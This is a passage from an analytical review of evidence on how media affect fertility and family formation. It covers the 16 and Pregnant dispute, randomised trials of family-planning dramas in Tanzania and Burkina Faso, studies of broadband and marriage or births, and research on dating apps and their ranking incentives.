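For Kearney and Levine's own period, the curved trends shrink the effect by a third, which would turn 4.3 percent into about 2.9 percent. Three of the four estimates remain significant. In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) complained that their critics left these results out of the later paper. The complaint is fair, because the results make it less convincing that a gradual drift explains the whole effect.

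### Ethnic groups and the recession

However, a trend fitted to earlier years cannot capture a new shock, and the show began near the low point of the recession. Between 2007 and 2010, unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 rose by 8.8 percentage points for white Americans, 10.5 for black Americans and 15.8 for Hispanic Americans. From 2005 to 2010, teenage births fell by 1.9 percent a year among white Americans, 2.9 percent among black Americans and 6.3 percent among Hispanic Americans.

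These differences matter because a market's ethnic mix was related to its MTV ratings. In the quarter of markets with the lowest ratings, 7.6 percent of the female population was black, compared with 20.3 percent in the quarter with the highest. If the recession reduced births more among black and Hispanic teenagers, births would have fallen faster in many of the markets with higher MTV ratings even without the show.

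The original equation included unemployment and ethnic mix but assumed that their influence on births stayed constant. When Jaeger and colleagues let both influences change over time, the show's estimated effect shrank to about a tenth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. When they let only the influence of ethnic mix change, the estimate shrank to about a third of its original size and was also not statistically significant.

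Kearney and Levine replied that the effect came largely from white teenagers, whose birth rates had been moving in parallel across markets. They saw no reason why trends among black and Hispanic teenagers should affect births among white teenagers. Their critics found it strange that white girls would respond most, since black and Hispanic girls watched the show at least as much. Kearney and Levine answered that a group's average viewing is weak evidence of how many of its members were open to persuasion. They added that the estimate for Hispanic teenagers was even larger than for white teenagers, though less precise.

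The result for white teenagers was also fragile, turning slightly positive and losing significance when Jaeger's team gave each market its own straight-line trend. Kearney and Levine considered this overfitting, which means adding so many adjustments that they absorb the effect being measured. That is a real risk when exposure and ethnic mix are correlated. But if the data cannot separate the show's effect from the changing influence of ethnic mix, they cannot establish that the show reduced births either.

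The critics also did not prove that the show had no effect. In one of their analyses, which let unemployment affect births differently according to a market's ethnic mix, births fell by an estimated 0.6 percent per rating point. The margin of error, from a 3.3 percent fall to a 2.2 percent rise, includes both zero and Kearney and Levine's estimate.

*The Role of New Media on Teen Sexual Behaviors and Fertility Outcomes* (Trudeau, 2016) compared girls aged 15 and 16 with women aged 19 and 20. According to Jaeger and colleagues, births in the younger group did not fall relative to the older group, although births to younger teenagers did fall more where the show's ratings were higher. The older women could also watch the show, so comparing the two groups would hide any effect common to both.

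### Tweets and searches

If the show changed behaviour, it might first have made viewers think about contraception. Kearney and Levine found that the share of tweets mentioning birth control was 12 percent higher on the day of a new episode than on other days in the same season, and 23 percent higher on the day after. They used only the 336 days in weeks with new episodes, out of 1,461 days of data.

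Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2019), in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, included the rest, and the result reversed. On days with a new episode, the share of tweets about birth control was about 15 percent lower than when MTV was showing no new episodes, and 31 percent lower than in the months before the show existed. (They give these gaps as 18 and 45 percent, which is how much higher the other periods were.)

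The comparison with early 2009 is weak. Daily tweets increased twelvefold between the show's first season and the last one in the data, so Twitter's users in 2012 were a very different group. Comparing days within a season largely avoids this problem, and Jaeger's team still found a rise on the day after an episode when they corrected 11 wrong broadcast dates. But two-thirds of new episodes aired on a Tuesday, and people may tweet about different things on different days of the week. The link disappeared when Jaeger and colleagues controlled for the day of the week and the month in their 2016 analysis.

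The evidence from Google searches was even weaker. Kearney and Levine found no significant national rise in searches for how to get birth control or an abortion in weeks with new episodes. They reported larger increases in places where the show was more popular, but the state comparison covered only 12 or 15 states.

In reply, Kearney and Levine called this part of their work "secondary and suggestive" and said that their finding on births did not depend on it. They also pointed to many tweets like "watching 16 and Pregnant makes me want to take birth control". These tweets show that the programme made some viewers think about contraception, but not how many went on to use it or how many would have done so anyway.

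### Why the places differed to begin with

Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, used the dispute to argue that researchers who compare trends should explain why the exposed and unexposed groups differed at the start, and why the cause of that difference would not also alter their trends. Similar past trends are encouraging, but they are not enough without that explanation.

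Their example is the height of boys and girls. The two groups have similar average heights for years, then girls become taller because they reach puberty earlier, and boys later overtake them. Suppose researchers gave girls, but not boys, a new school lunch at age 13. A difference-in-differences analysis might find that the lunch had stunted the girls' growth. The result would look convincing because the two groups had grown almost identically for years, and only someone who knew about puberty would see the mistake.

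Kearney and Levine's equation also assumes that, without the show, births would have fallen by the same percentage everywhere. Kahn-Lang and Lang suggest one way this assumption could fail. In the invented example below, in both markets, intended births stay constant and unintended births fall by a fifth. The figures are annual teenage births per 1,000 girls.

| Market | Intended births | Unintended births, before and after | All births, before and after | Change |
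|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches little MTV | 20 | 10 → 8 | 30 → 28 | −7% |
| Watches a lot of MTV | 20 | 25 → 20 | 45 → 40 | −11% |

The extra 4 points would appear in the equation as an effect of the show, even though nobody in either market had responded to it. Measuring absolute changes would not help here, because births fell by 5 in one market and 2 in the other. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, still call the choice between percentages and absolute numbers an "ever-bothersome question".

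Kahn-Lang and Lang took neither side. They agreed with Kearney and Levine that a longer run of earlier data is not always a better guide than a shorter one, but thought that conflicting results from the two should reduce confidence in both. The known reasons for differences in MTV viewing weaken the original estimate. One was ethnic mix, which was also related to how births changed in the recession. Births did fall faster where more young people had watched MTV, and the show may have contributed, but the evidence is too weak to establish that it did. The 4.3 percent estimate should not serve as a benchmark for how much a programme can reduce births.

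### Changes that reach everyone at once

Changes to a feed usually present the same problem. If a platform raises the weight on replies for all its users on the same day, no one keeps the old ranking. Researchers could compare counties where many people use the app with counties where few do, but the high-use counties will probably be younger and more urban. A recession, a rise in rents or a new abortion law could then change births differently in the two groups, which would look like an effect of the feed.

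A feed would in some ways be harder to study than *16 and Pregnant*. Although MTV's schedule was public, Kearney and Levine misdated 11 of 53 episodes by a day. Outsiders often don't know when a platform changed its ranking. Platforms also adjust their systems frequently, so the months before one change may include the effects of several others.

Studies of Globo and the iPhone avoided this problem because Globo spread gradually and AT&T had an exclusive contract for the iPhone. However, critics could similarly dispute whether birth rates in AT&T's territory were already following a different trend. A platform could create a much cleaner comparison by introducing a new ranking in randomly chosen places well before introducing it elsewhere.

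## Randomised trials of dramas meant to change family planning

MTV showed *16 and Pregnant* to the whole country at once, so economists had to rely on differences in how many people watched. Organisations that make dramas to promote family planning can choose where to broadcast them, and some have let researchers choose the places at random. In one such trial, a radio campaign in Burkina Faso raised contraceptive use by 17 percent and probably reduced births. The evidence for most other dramas of this kind is much weaker.

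### Sabido's serials

Many of these dramas follow a method that Miguel Sabido developed in the 1970s at Televisa, Mexico's largest commercial television network. His first serial to use it, *Ven Conmigo*, ran from 1975 to 1976 and encouraged adults to enrol in literacy classes. It drew higher ratings than Televisa's ordinary soap operas, according to a short profile of the serial by The Communication Initiative.

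Sabido then turned to family planning with *Acompáñame* ("Accompany Me"), which ran for nine months in 1977 and 1978. *Television and Fertility* (Basten, 2010) reproduces the plot, which follows three sisters. Amanda plans her three children and raises them in harmony. Raquel refuses to have more than one child, and that child grows up neglected. Esperanza does not believe in contraceptives and ends up in a shack with more children than her husband can support. The model family has three children, so the lesson was to plan a family, not necessarily a very small one.

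Sabido's method uses characters who set a good example, characters who set a bad one, and "transitional" characters who start out undecided, resemble the audience, and prosper once they adopt the recommended behaviour. The method draws on social learning theory, which holds that people learn partly by watching what happens to others.

The evidence cited for *Acompáñame* is that contraceptive sales in Mexico reportedly rose by 23 percent in a year, compared with 7 percent the year before, and the number of women enrolling in family planning clinics rose by 33 percent after a slight fall. Basten takes these figures from Population Media Center, which makes such dramas, and they only compare one year with the next. The Mexican government was promoting smaller families on billboards and the radio in the same period, which could also have led women to enrol.

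*From Watching to Calling* (2023) examines 11,878 calls to a sexual health hotline that accompanied *Vencer el Miedo*, a 2020 Mexican serial. The number of calls and the type of caller changed after key moments in the plot, in a pattern that gives some evidence that transitional characters and their likeness to viewers matter. The timing makes it plausible that the story prompted the calls, but we can't tell from it whether the callers went on to use contraception.

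### A radio serial that one region did not receive

Everett Rogers, Peter Vaughan and colleagues had a better comparison in Tanzania. From 1993, seven radio stations broadcast *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times"), a soap opera about family planning and HIV. An eighth station, in the Dodoma area, broadcast other programmes until 1995. The researchers surveyed about 2,750 households every year from 1993 to 1997. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2012) compiled the main results below, which are changes in percentage points except for the ideal number of children.

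| Outcome | Areas with the serial, 1993–95 | Dodoma without it, 1993–95 | Dodoma with it, 1995–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe they can determine their family size | +11 | +6 | +19 |
| Approve of family planning | +3 | −6 | +5 |
| Ideal number of children | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Married women using family planning | +10 | −11 | +16 |
| Married women currently pregnant | −3 | +1 | −7 |

The serial had no significant effect on the number of children people wanted or on the share of women who were pregnant in 1995. The researchers did not report births. Their most striking result is on contraception, where the first two columns differ by 10 − (−11) = 21 points.

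More than half of that difference comes from the fall in Dodoma, which is hard to explain. According to The Communication Initiative's *A Staged Model of Communication Effects*, a summary of a later paper on the same surveys, the share of married women in Dodoma using family planning went from 65 percent in 1993 to 54 percent in 1995 and 70 percent in 1997. But clinic records from Dodoma show that the number of people getting contraceptives kept rising slowly. The 1995 survey may have reached fewer women who used contraception. If so, it made Dodoma seem to fall behind without the serial and then catch up once the serial arrived. An earlier set of results, in The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data*, gave a difference of 13 points instead of 21.

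The clinic records are more convincing. Before the serial began, the number of people getting contraceptives at an average clinic was rising by 0.7 a month in the areas that would receive it and by 0.5 in Dodoma. Over the next two years, the monthly increase was 1.6 where the serial aired and 0.6 in Dodoma. When Dodoma got the serial, its estimated monthly increase was 1.2, but the margin of error ran from about 0.3 to 2.1, so growth there may not have sped up at all.

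GiveWell considered the study only weak evidence that the serial caused these changes. Dodoma was richer than the other areas, and the researchers had not chosen it at random. Access to family planning services also grew faster in the areas with the serial. Between 1993 and 1997, the share of people with access in their own village rose from 45 to 78 percent in those areas, but only from 73 to 87 percent in Dodoma. The new services could have brought more people to clinics even without the serial.

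In a reply that GiveWell published, Vaughan and two colleagues argued that any factor unique to Dodoma that had held back change would have had to disappear just as the serial arrived, which they found implausible. This is a fair answer to most of GiveWell's objections, but it doesn't address the possibility that the 1995 survey was misleading. They also pointed out that their statistical models allowed for access to services and other radio programmes about family planning.

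When a programme runs in a single region, any local event there can look like an effect of the programme, even if the region was chosen at random. GiveWell found only one trial that it classed as randomised, and that trial had a similar weakness. Researchers compared two townships near Shanghai, with 748 participants in all, and gave one township a year of radio broadcasts, videos, home visits and free condoms. The share of participants there using condoms as their main contraceptive rose from 4 to 10 percent. The free condoms may well have caused this increase without the broadcasts.

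### Radios and programmes assigned at random

In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) randomised both access to radio and what stations broadcast in Burkina Faso. They worked with 16 community stations whose signals barely overlapped. Eight stations, picked at random, broadcast a family planning campaign from June 2016 to December 2018, while the other eight kept their usual programmes. In both kinds of area, the researchers also randomly selected half of the households without a radio to receive a solar-powered one. They interviewed 7,515 women in 252 villages before the campaign and reached nearly 90 percent of them again at the end.

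The campaign mixed drama and discussion and was not a serial in Sabido's style. The stations played a 90-second spot in a local language ten times a day and ran an hour-long phone-in three times a week. The spots told stories that built to a decision. An actor playing "Commandant Zabra" regularly phoned in to repeat common myths about contraception so the others on the programme could correct him. The campaign took up 4 percent of airtime but 17 percent of peak listening hours.

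The table shows the approximate share of women using modern contraception, mainly implants, injections and pills, at the end of the trial. It covers only women who had no radio at the start.

| What the local station broadcast | Not assigned a radio | Assigned a radio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual programmes | 33% | 28% | −4.6 points |
| Usual programmes and the campaign | 33% | 38% | +5.3 points |

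Getting a radio made women less likely to use contraception in one set of areas and more likely in the other, so the direction of radio's medium effect varied even within one country over the same two years. The 9.9-point difference between the two results is a content effect, because it measures what the campaign changed among women offered the same access.

The fall in the first row is barely statistically significant, and its true size could be between about 0.2 and 9 points. The 9.9-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from a comparison of only 16 stations.

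Ordinary radio reduced the use of contraception, which is surprising because the stations had no conservative agenda and all 16 had agreed to run the campaign. Glennerster and her colleagues suspect the cause was call-in shows, in which listeners often condemned family planning and presenters felt unprepared to contradict them. Most women in these villages did not use contraception, so hearing more of their neighbours' opinions may have made the women who did use it feel unusual. The fall was largest, at 8.7 points, among women who had wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception when the trial began. Their wishes about family size did not change.

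This explanation could also reconcile the result with the fall in births when Globo reached Brazilian towns. Globo brought rural viewers into a national audience that had smaller families than they did, while community radio in Burkina Faso exposed women to the views of people much like themselves. In both cases, people would have moved towards the norms of the audience they joined. But this is a conjecture, since the researchers did not randomise how many call-in shows each station broadcast.

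Glennerster and colleagues also compared all the women in the two sets of areas, most of whom lived in households that already had a radio. Use of modern contraception was 5.1 percentage points higher where the campaign ran, up from 29.5 percent. They estimate that the campaign persuaded about 8 percent of the women who heard it and would not otherwise have used contraception.

Women who have listened to a campaign for two and a half years might falsely report using contraception because they know it is the approved answer, but clinic records make this less likely. Government data from 838 health centres show that centres in campaign areas gave out 11 percent more injections and 21 percent more packs of pills, though the increase in pills was not statistically significant.

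### From attitudes to births

People's opinions of a programme can be a poor guide to their behaviour. Basten describes an analysis of 500 letters from viewers of *Hum Log*, an Indian serial of the 1980s that promoted smaller families. In 71 percent of the letters, the writer agreed that people should limit family size, but only 7 percent showed any change in behaviour because of the show. Even that 7 percent includes people who had signed up to donate their eyes after a story about a grandmother with cancer. People who write to a television programme are also likely to be its keenest viewers.

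Comparing listeners with non-listeners is no more reliable. In Tanzania, 66 percent of established contraceptive users listened to *Twende na Wakati*, compared with 10 percent of people who had not yet thought about using contraception. The serial may have persuaded some of the users, but people who already use contraception are also more likely to enjoy a drama about it.

In Burkina Faso, by contrast, the campaign changed behaviour without significantly changing the number of children women considered ideal or attitudes to gender roles. It did correct false beliefs. In campaign areas, 17 percent of women thought that modern contraception causes sterility, compared with 26 percent elsewhere. The campaign worked best on women who were already inclined to use contraception. Among women using it at the start, 59 percent in campaign areas were using it at the end, compared with 48 percent elsewhere.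 The campaign had no effect on women who neither used contraception nor felt a need for it.

The campaign seems to have worked by informing people rather than by changing their ideas of what a family should look like. Its effect would probably be smaller in a country where most people already know how contraceptives work and can easily get them.

More contraception does not always mean fewer births. Some women switch from one method to another, or use contraception to space out children they would have had anyway. Basten cites research in Ghana which found that family planning messages on the radio and in print substantially increased the use of modern contraception but had no significant effect on fertility.

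Glennerster and colleagues measured births, but only over one year. In campaign areas, 15.9 percent of women had given birth in the 12 months before the final survey, compared with 17.4 percent elsewhere. That is 15 fewer births a year per 1,000 women, about three times the estimated effect of Globo's signal in Brazil. The estimate is not quite significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.069), and the researchers had not specified births as an outcome in advance. But a 9 percent fall is about what demographers would expect from the rise in contraception.

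The paper's estimate of total births avoided looks wrong. The estimate is 1,600 a year among the 625,000 women within reach of the campaign, at a cost of $770 per birth avoided. But 1.5 percent of 625,000 is about 9,400, which would lower the cost to roughly $130.

The fall may also be partly due to women postponing births. The births in that year came from pregnancies that began roughly 9 to 21 months into the campaign, and one of the campaign's messages was that mothers benefit from longer gaps between births. To find out, researchers would have to interview the same women again years later.

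Some dramas are not mainly about family size. *MTV Shuga*, for example, is a television drama meant to change behaviour related to HIV. Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera ran a trial of it with 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations in southern Nigeria. A summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, lists the trial's outcomes as infectious disease, HIV and sexual and reproductive health, without mentioning births. The researchers invited the treatment group to screenings, so the trial can measure how the drama affects people who see it, but not how many would choose to watch it at home, where it would compete with everything else on television.

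Researchers can also randomise messages on social media. Glennerster and colleagues mention an experiment in Indonesia in which celebrities' tweets promoted vaccination. A similar trial could promote contraception, but it would need very many participants to detect a change in births, because only a small share would have a baby in any one year.

### Who evaluates the dramas

Most of the evidence on these dramas comes from people with a stake in them. Population Media Center did research for *Vencer el Miedo*, trained its writers and advised on its storylines, and now promotes *From Watching to Calling* on a page of evidence for the serial's success. Vaughan and the two colleagues who replied to GiveWell all disclosed professional ties to organisations that use such dramas. Joanna Murray works for Development Media International, the charity that ran the campaign in Burkina Faso, though she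 did not handle or analyse the data.

These ties make publication bias more likely, though they don't make the findings false. A producer has little reason to publicise an evaluation that found no effect, and journals tend to prefer positive results. GiveWell found more than 20 studies of soap operas in developing countries, and most only compared listeners with non-listeners or surveyed people before and after the broadcasts. *Effects of an Entertainment-Education Radio Soap Opera on Family Planning and HIV*, by Vaughan, Regis and St. Catherine, for example, relied mainly on national surveys before and after a serial in St Lucia. If such studies are more likely to appear when they report success, we can learn little from even a long list of successes about how often these dramas work.

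Bias can also arise within a single study. Suppose a programme has no effect, and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Glennerster and colleagues guarded against this by registering contraceptive use as their main outcome in advance. Their results have also been fairly stable. *The media or the message*, a 2021 draft, put the campaign's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 5.1 in the 2026 version.

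Vaughan and his colleagues told GiveWell that randomised trials were often impractical for such programmes, because producers want to work where the need is greatest. They also thought it hard to justify withholding a programme once there was good evidence that it worked. Development Media International has nevertheless run two randomised trials of its campaigns in Burkina Faso. The first, involving 14 radio stations, tested a campaign to reduce child deaths. Clinic records showed that more parents sought care for their children, but household surveys did not show this, and the campaign had no detectable effect on child deaths.

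## Home broadband, online dating and marriage

Economists have linked home broadband to more marriages among young American adults, fewer births to American teenagers and more births to educated women in Germany, even though broadband, unlike a family planning drama, carried no message about how many children to have. Broadband also made it easier to meet a partner online, often through a dating service. A dating service is a recommender system that ranks possible partners, so it could affect family formation more directly than a feed of posts. Researchers have studied what happened as these services spread, but have not isolated the effect of their rankings.

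### Marriage among young Americans

American homes had almost no broadband before 1996. By the end of 2005 there were about 14 residential high-speed lines per 100 people, but the number varied widely between states. In *The impact of Internet diffusion on marriage rates*, Bellou (2015) used this variation in a difference-in-differences study of 180,660 white Americans aged 21 to 30, surveyed in 1990–1995 and 2001–2006. Bellou controlled for wages, schooling, the ratio of men to women and other local conditions.

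For each extra broadband line per 100 people, the share who had ever married was 0.52 percentage points higher, or 7.3 points for 14 lines. Bellou also used an instrumental variable, the number of home telephones per family in 1955, which ranged from 0.40 in Mississippi to 1.21 in New Jersey. States that took up the telephone early also took up broadband early. This method gave a larger effect of 1.3 points per line, or 18.2 points for 14 lines.

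Bellou concludes that broadband left marriage rates 13 to 33 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The range was 13 to 30 percent in the working paper that IZA's *Search and mating* summarises. But the calculation divides the effect by the 54.8 percent who had married in 1990, rather than by the share who would have married without broadband. The actual share in 2006 was 41.2 percent, so the estimates imply the following.

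| Method | Married by 2006 | Would have married without broadband | Increase due to broadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 41.2% | 33.9% | 21% |
| Instrumental variable | 41.2% | 23.0% | 79% |

The second row is hard to believe, because it implies that marriage among people in their twenties would have fallen by more than half in 16 years. Bellou projects a much smaller fall. If the share had dropped by as many points after 1990 as it did between 1974 and 1990, it would have reached 36.2 percent in 2006, only 5 points below the actual figure.

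The telephone instrument has a weakness that also came up in the dispute over *16 and Pregnant*. Bellou argues that whatever made some states early adopters was stable, so the state term removes it. But the effect of a stable characteristic can change over time. If marriage declined faster after 2000 in states like Mississippi than in states like New Jersey, for any reason, the difference would appear in the estimates as an effect of broadband.

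The placebo tests are more reassuring. The growth of broadband in 2000–2005 did not predict changes in marriage, divorce or childbearing in 1985–1990, before broadband existed. A trend already under way in the late 1980s is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though a later one might.

Even if the effect is real, broadband may only have led people to marry sooner. Bellou found no effect at ages 31 to 35, and noted that the share of Americans who marry by 40 had fallen much less than the share who marry young. But the result for the older group is not decisive, because most of them had married before broadband arrived.

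### Births to American teenagers

Broadband seems to have reduced teenage births. Guldi and Herbst (2015), in the working paper *Offline Effects of Online Connecting*, estimate that broadband explains at least 13 percent of the fall in the American teenage birth rate between 1999 and 2007. They compared counties that gained access at different times, using reports that internet providers had to file for every zip code where they had a customer. These reports are a crude measure of teenagers' home access, since a zip code counted even if its only customer was a business.

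Guldi and Herbst suggest that broadband could lower births by spreading information about contraception, reducing the time teenagers spend together, and creating jobs that make early motherhood more costly. It could also help teenagers find partners, which would tend to raise births. The estimates point towards more contraception and less sex, but neither change is statistically significant, and they show no sign of an effect on abortions.

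The fall was concentrated in metropolitan areas. Internet companies had good reason to expand first into prosperous, growing places, where teenage births might have been about to fall anyway. County and year terms don't remove that difference in trends.

Whatever the explanation, ranked social feeds can have contributed little, because MySpace started in 2003 and Facebook did not admit teenagers until 2006, near the end of the period. If broadband lowered teenage births, the effect came almost entirely from the medium itself.

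### The German telephone network

*Does broadband Internet affect fertility?* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2019) uses a better source of variation, an accidental feature of the layout of Germany's telephone network. This approach came from earlier research by Oliver Falck and colleagues on broadband and voting.

Early German broadband, known as DSL, ran over the copper telephone wires that connected each home to a local exchange. Most exchanges dated from the 1960s. In thinly populated areas, the telephone company had put them wherever it could find a suitable building or plot of land, since phone calls worked equally well over three kilometres of wire or five.

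Distance from the telephone exchange began to matter with DSL. Beyond about 4.2 kilometres, some of the copper had to be replaced with fibre, which made a connection much more expensive. About a third of West German municipalities could not get the first generation of DSL. Two similar villages could therefore have very different internet access because of where an exchange had been placed forty years earlier.

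Billari and colleagues used the exact location of each home in a large German household survey to work out which homes were beyond the limit. They also recorded whether those homes could connect to another exchange nearby. A third instrument came from East Germany, where after reunification engineers gave some areas a modern fibre-optic telephone system that turned out to be incompatible with DSL.

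The calculation has two steps, like the one Kearney and Levine used for MTV. In the first, living beyond 4.2 kilometres lowered the chance of having DSL by 12.4 percentage points among educated women aged 25 to 45. If distance were the only instrument, the second step would amount to a simple division. Suppose that women beyond the limit were 1.65 points less likely to have a baby in a given year. Then:

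effect of DSL = 1.65 ÷ 12.4 = 0.133

Billari and colleagues report that home broadband raised educated women's yearly chance of a birth by 13.3 percentage points between 2008 and 2012. They found no significant effect on men, women under 25 or less educated women. "Educated" here includes anyone with an intermediate or academic school certificate, about two-thirds of the sample.

An effect of 13.3 points cannot apply to all educated women. On average, only 7.2 percent of them had a baby in a given year, and about 82 percent of the people surveyed had DSL, so adding 13.3 points for every woman with DSL would imply more births than there were. Billari and colleagues stress that the estimate covers only people whose access depended on where the exchange was, and that its size is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 1 to 25 points.

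They also compared counties, and report that an increase in DSL coverage of one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) raised the total fertility rate by 23 percent. That would be about 0.33 children per woman, but the typical difference in fertility between counties was only 0.13. The figure makes more sense as the effect of going from no coverage to full coverage. Both analyses provide better evidence that broadband raised births than of how large the increase was.

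The instrument is convincing only if families on either side of the 4.2-kilometre limit were otherwise alike. Homes far from an exchange tend to be in the countryside, and the analysis controls for rural location, income and education. In a placebo test, Billari and colleagues found no effect of dial-up internet on births in 2000–2004, but the test could hardly have detected one because their instruments do not predict who had dial-up. A more informative test would check whether women beyond the limit already had fewer children before DSL existed.

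### Working from home

Billari and colleagues think DSL helped educated women combine a job with children. Among these women, it raised the chance of working from home by 29 percentage points and of working part-time by 35 points. It also added 3.7 hours of childcare on an average weekday. The extra births were mainly second and later children, and DSL had no significant effect on marriage. Both findings fit their explanation better than the idea that women used the internet to find husbands.

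Some of this evidence could show effects of births rather than causes. Women often switch to part-time work and spend more time on childcare after having a baby, whatever the reason for the birth. The result on working from home is more relevant, but it is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

N-IUSSP's *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*, a summary of the research, warns of a "digital divide" in which broadband helps educated people have the children they want but does nothing for others, whose jobs are less flexible. This is plausible, but the data do not establish it. The estimate for less educated women is a fall of 7.4 points, with a margin of error of about 24 points either way, so the effect on them could be as large as on educated women.

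The American and German results are compatible, because the internet can make early motherhood less likely and also make a second child easier to combine with a career. A single average effect of the internet on births would hide both effects. If the German explanation is right, ranking played no part in the German result, since a fast connection lets a mother work from home whatever her feeds show her.

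### How dating services rank people

More couples now meet online than in any other way. According to survey data in *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026), more than 40 percent of heterosexual American couples who met in 2021 met online, up from about a tenth in the early 2000s.

Early dating websites asked for a lot of information. eHarmony used a 258-question questionnaire to suggest matches. Other sites based suggestions on users' stated preferences, their browsing or both, and users could often search the whole database by age or height. Apps such as Tinder instead show one profile at a time. The user swipes right to like it or left to reject it, and two people can usually talk only if each has liked the other's profile. Many apps also limit the number of likes. The order of profiles therefore matters a great deal, since a user may never see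 someone far down the queue.

Easier search does not necessarily lead to more couples. Suppose that possible partners vary in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that considering each one costs an amount *c* in time and effort. A person who already has an offer of quality *r* should keep looking as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the cost. The expected improvement from one more candidate is (1 − r)²/2, so the lowest quality worth accepting is the *r* at which:

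(1 − r)² ÷ 2 = c

When *c* is 0.08, *r* is 0.6, so the person accepts 40 percent of candidates. If an app cuts *c* to 0.005, *r* rises to 0.9 and the person accepts only 10 percent. Users would then pair off sooner only if the app showed them more than four times as many candidates in the same period. Otherwise they would end up with better partners but stay single for longer.

### Tinder at American colleges

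Tinder's founders promoted the app through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at many American colleges. They visited chapters, hired members as representatives and held parties only for people who had downloaded the app. Büyükeren and colleagues used this strategy as a natural experiment. They compared fraternity and sorority members with other students at the same college in the same semester, before and after Tinder took off in the summer of 2013. Their data come from a health survey with about 1.1 million responses between 2008 and 2019.

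After Tinder's launch, members had 0.22 more sexual partners a year relative to other students, whose average had been fairly stable. The share who had had sex in the past year rose by 3.1 percentage points. The share living with a partner and reports of relationship problems did not change. Chlamydia diagnoses and sexual assaults also increased. Büyükeren and colleagues conclude that apps encourage people to try more partners before settling down.

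The main analysis may have missed an effect on long-term relationships. In a second analysis, Büyükeren and colleagues compared colleges with many fraternity and sorority members to colleges with few. Where there were many, students who were not members became more likely to live with a partner after Tinder arrived. These students are also the comparison group in the main analysis, so their increase could have hidden a similar one among members. The problem is probably not severe, because the economists' main results held when they used only non-members at colleges with very few fraternities and sororities.

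The second analysis implies that a rise of 0.285 percentage points in the share of people using Tinder on an average day would raise the share of students living with a partner by 2.1 points, about seven times as much. The daily figure misses many people who use the app only occasionally, but the effect still seems large for one app.

Neither analysis can show whether Tinder affected marriage or births. The median student in the survey was 20 and only 11 percent lived with a partner. Someone who dates more people at 20 might marry later or might learn what they want and marry at the same age as everyone else. In an earlier conference abstract for the same project, Xiong, Makarin and Buyukeren (2023) also reported a rise in unplanned pregnancies, but pregnancy is not among the outcomes described in the 2026 article.

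### Dating services, marriage and divorce

Ershov, Fong and Yildirim studied marriage directly in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, a working paper dated January 2026. They combined county records of marriages and divorces with data from panels of people who let companies track their internet or phone use. They covered dating websites from 2002 to 2013 and dating apps from 2017 to 2023, excluding 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The table shows the estimated change in the year after use of dating services in a county rose by 1 percent.

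| Type of use | Marriages | Divorces |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, all users | No significant change | +0.50% |
| Websites, users under 35 | +0.23% | No significant change |
| Websites, users 35 and over | No significant change | +0.47% |
| Apps, all users | −0.40% | −0.33% |

The result for young website users agrees with Bellou's finding that broadband increased marriage among people in their twenties. Older users were more likely to be married already, and a website full of possible partners may have made leaving a marriage more attractive. For apps, Ershov and colleagues suggest that swiping made search so easy, and profiles so uninformative, that people kept looking.

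These estimates depend heavily on an instrumental variable. A county with many single people will have many dating app users and perhaps few marriages, even if the app has no effect. Ershov and colleagues therefore predicted app use in each county from use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. Apps can show users people who are up to 160 kilometres away, so more users in one county make the app more useful in nearby counties.

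But counties 50 kilometres apart share much else, including employers, house prices and local culture. If rents rise across a region, people in all its counties may put off marriage and spend more time on dating apps. The economists ran a placebo test in which they replaced the nearby counties with randomly chosen ones, and the effects disappeared. But random counties don't share a regional economy either, so the test cannot distinguish the influence of apps from that of the region.

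The instrument is also weak, because it predicts local use poorly once the analysis allows for similarities between observations. A common rule of thumb is that the strength statistic should be at least 10. It is between 2 and 3 for the main results here, compared with about 15 for educated women in the German study. Ershov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that other distance bands gave stronger instruments and effects in the same direction. Without the instrument, they found no significant link between dating services and either marriage or divorce.

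The size of the app effect is another reason for caution. If it held for large changes, doubling the use of dating apps would cut marriages by about a quarter within a year. The fall in divorces is also strange. The economists point out that fewer marriages lead to fewer divorces, but most couples who divorce in a given year married long before, so a fall in marriages should take years to reduce divorces by nearly as much.

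Two independent sources provide modest support for the claim that dating websites helped some young people marry. The evidence that apps now reduce marriage comes mainly from one weak instrument.

### Does a dating service want its users to leave?

When two users become a couple, a dating service usually loses both. Match.com charges a monthly fee, while Plenty of Fish and OkCupid have relied on advertising, but either way a user who stays longer brings in more money. If two subscribers each pay $20 a month and would otherwise have stayed for another six months, the company loses $240 in fees. A ranking system trained only to maximise time on the app or subscription income could learn to show people who keep a user swiping but are unlikely to become a partner.

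But keeping people single may not be good business. Users who find nobody also give up, and app use has declined since 2019 in data from Ershov and colleagues. Couples who met on an app may recommend it to friends, and a service with a good reputation can attract more subscribers or charge more. Hinge advertises itself as the "dating app designed to be deleted", and its sister company Tinder has said that most of its users want meaningful relationships. These statements are marketing, but they suggest the companies see some commercial value in helping users find partners.

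The evidence does not show which incentive is stronger. Ershov and colleagues used ChatGPT, with some checks by hand, to sort services into those aimed at serious relationships and those aimed at casual dating. A 1 percent rise in the use of relationship apps lowered marriages by 0.18 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for casual apps. If the estimates are right, relationship apps do no better than casual ones at producing marriages. This could be because their ranking keeps users searching, but easy search would have the same effect even if an app ranked profiles entirely in its users' interests.

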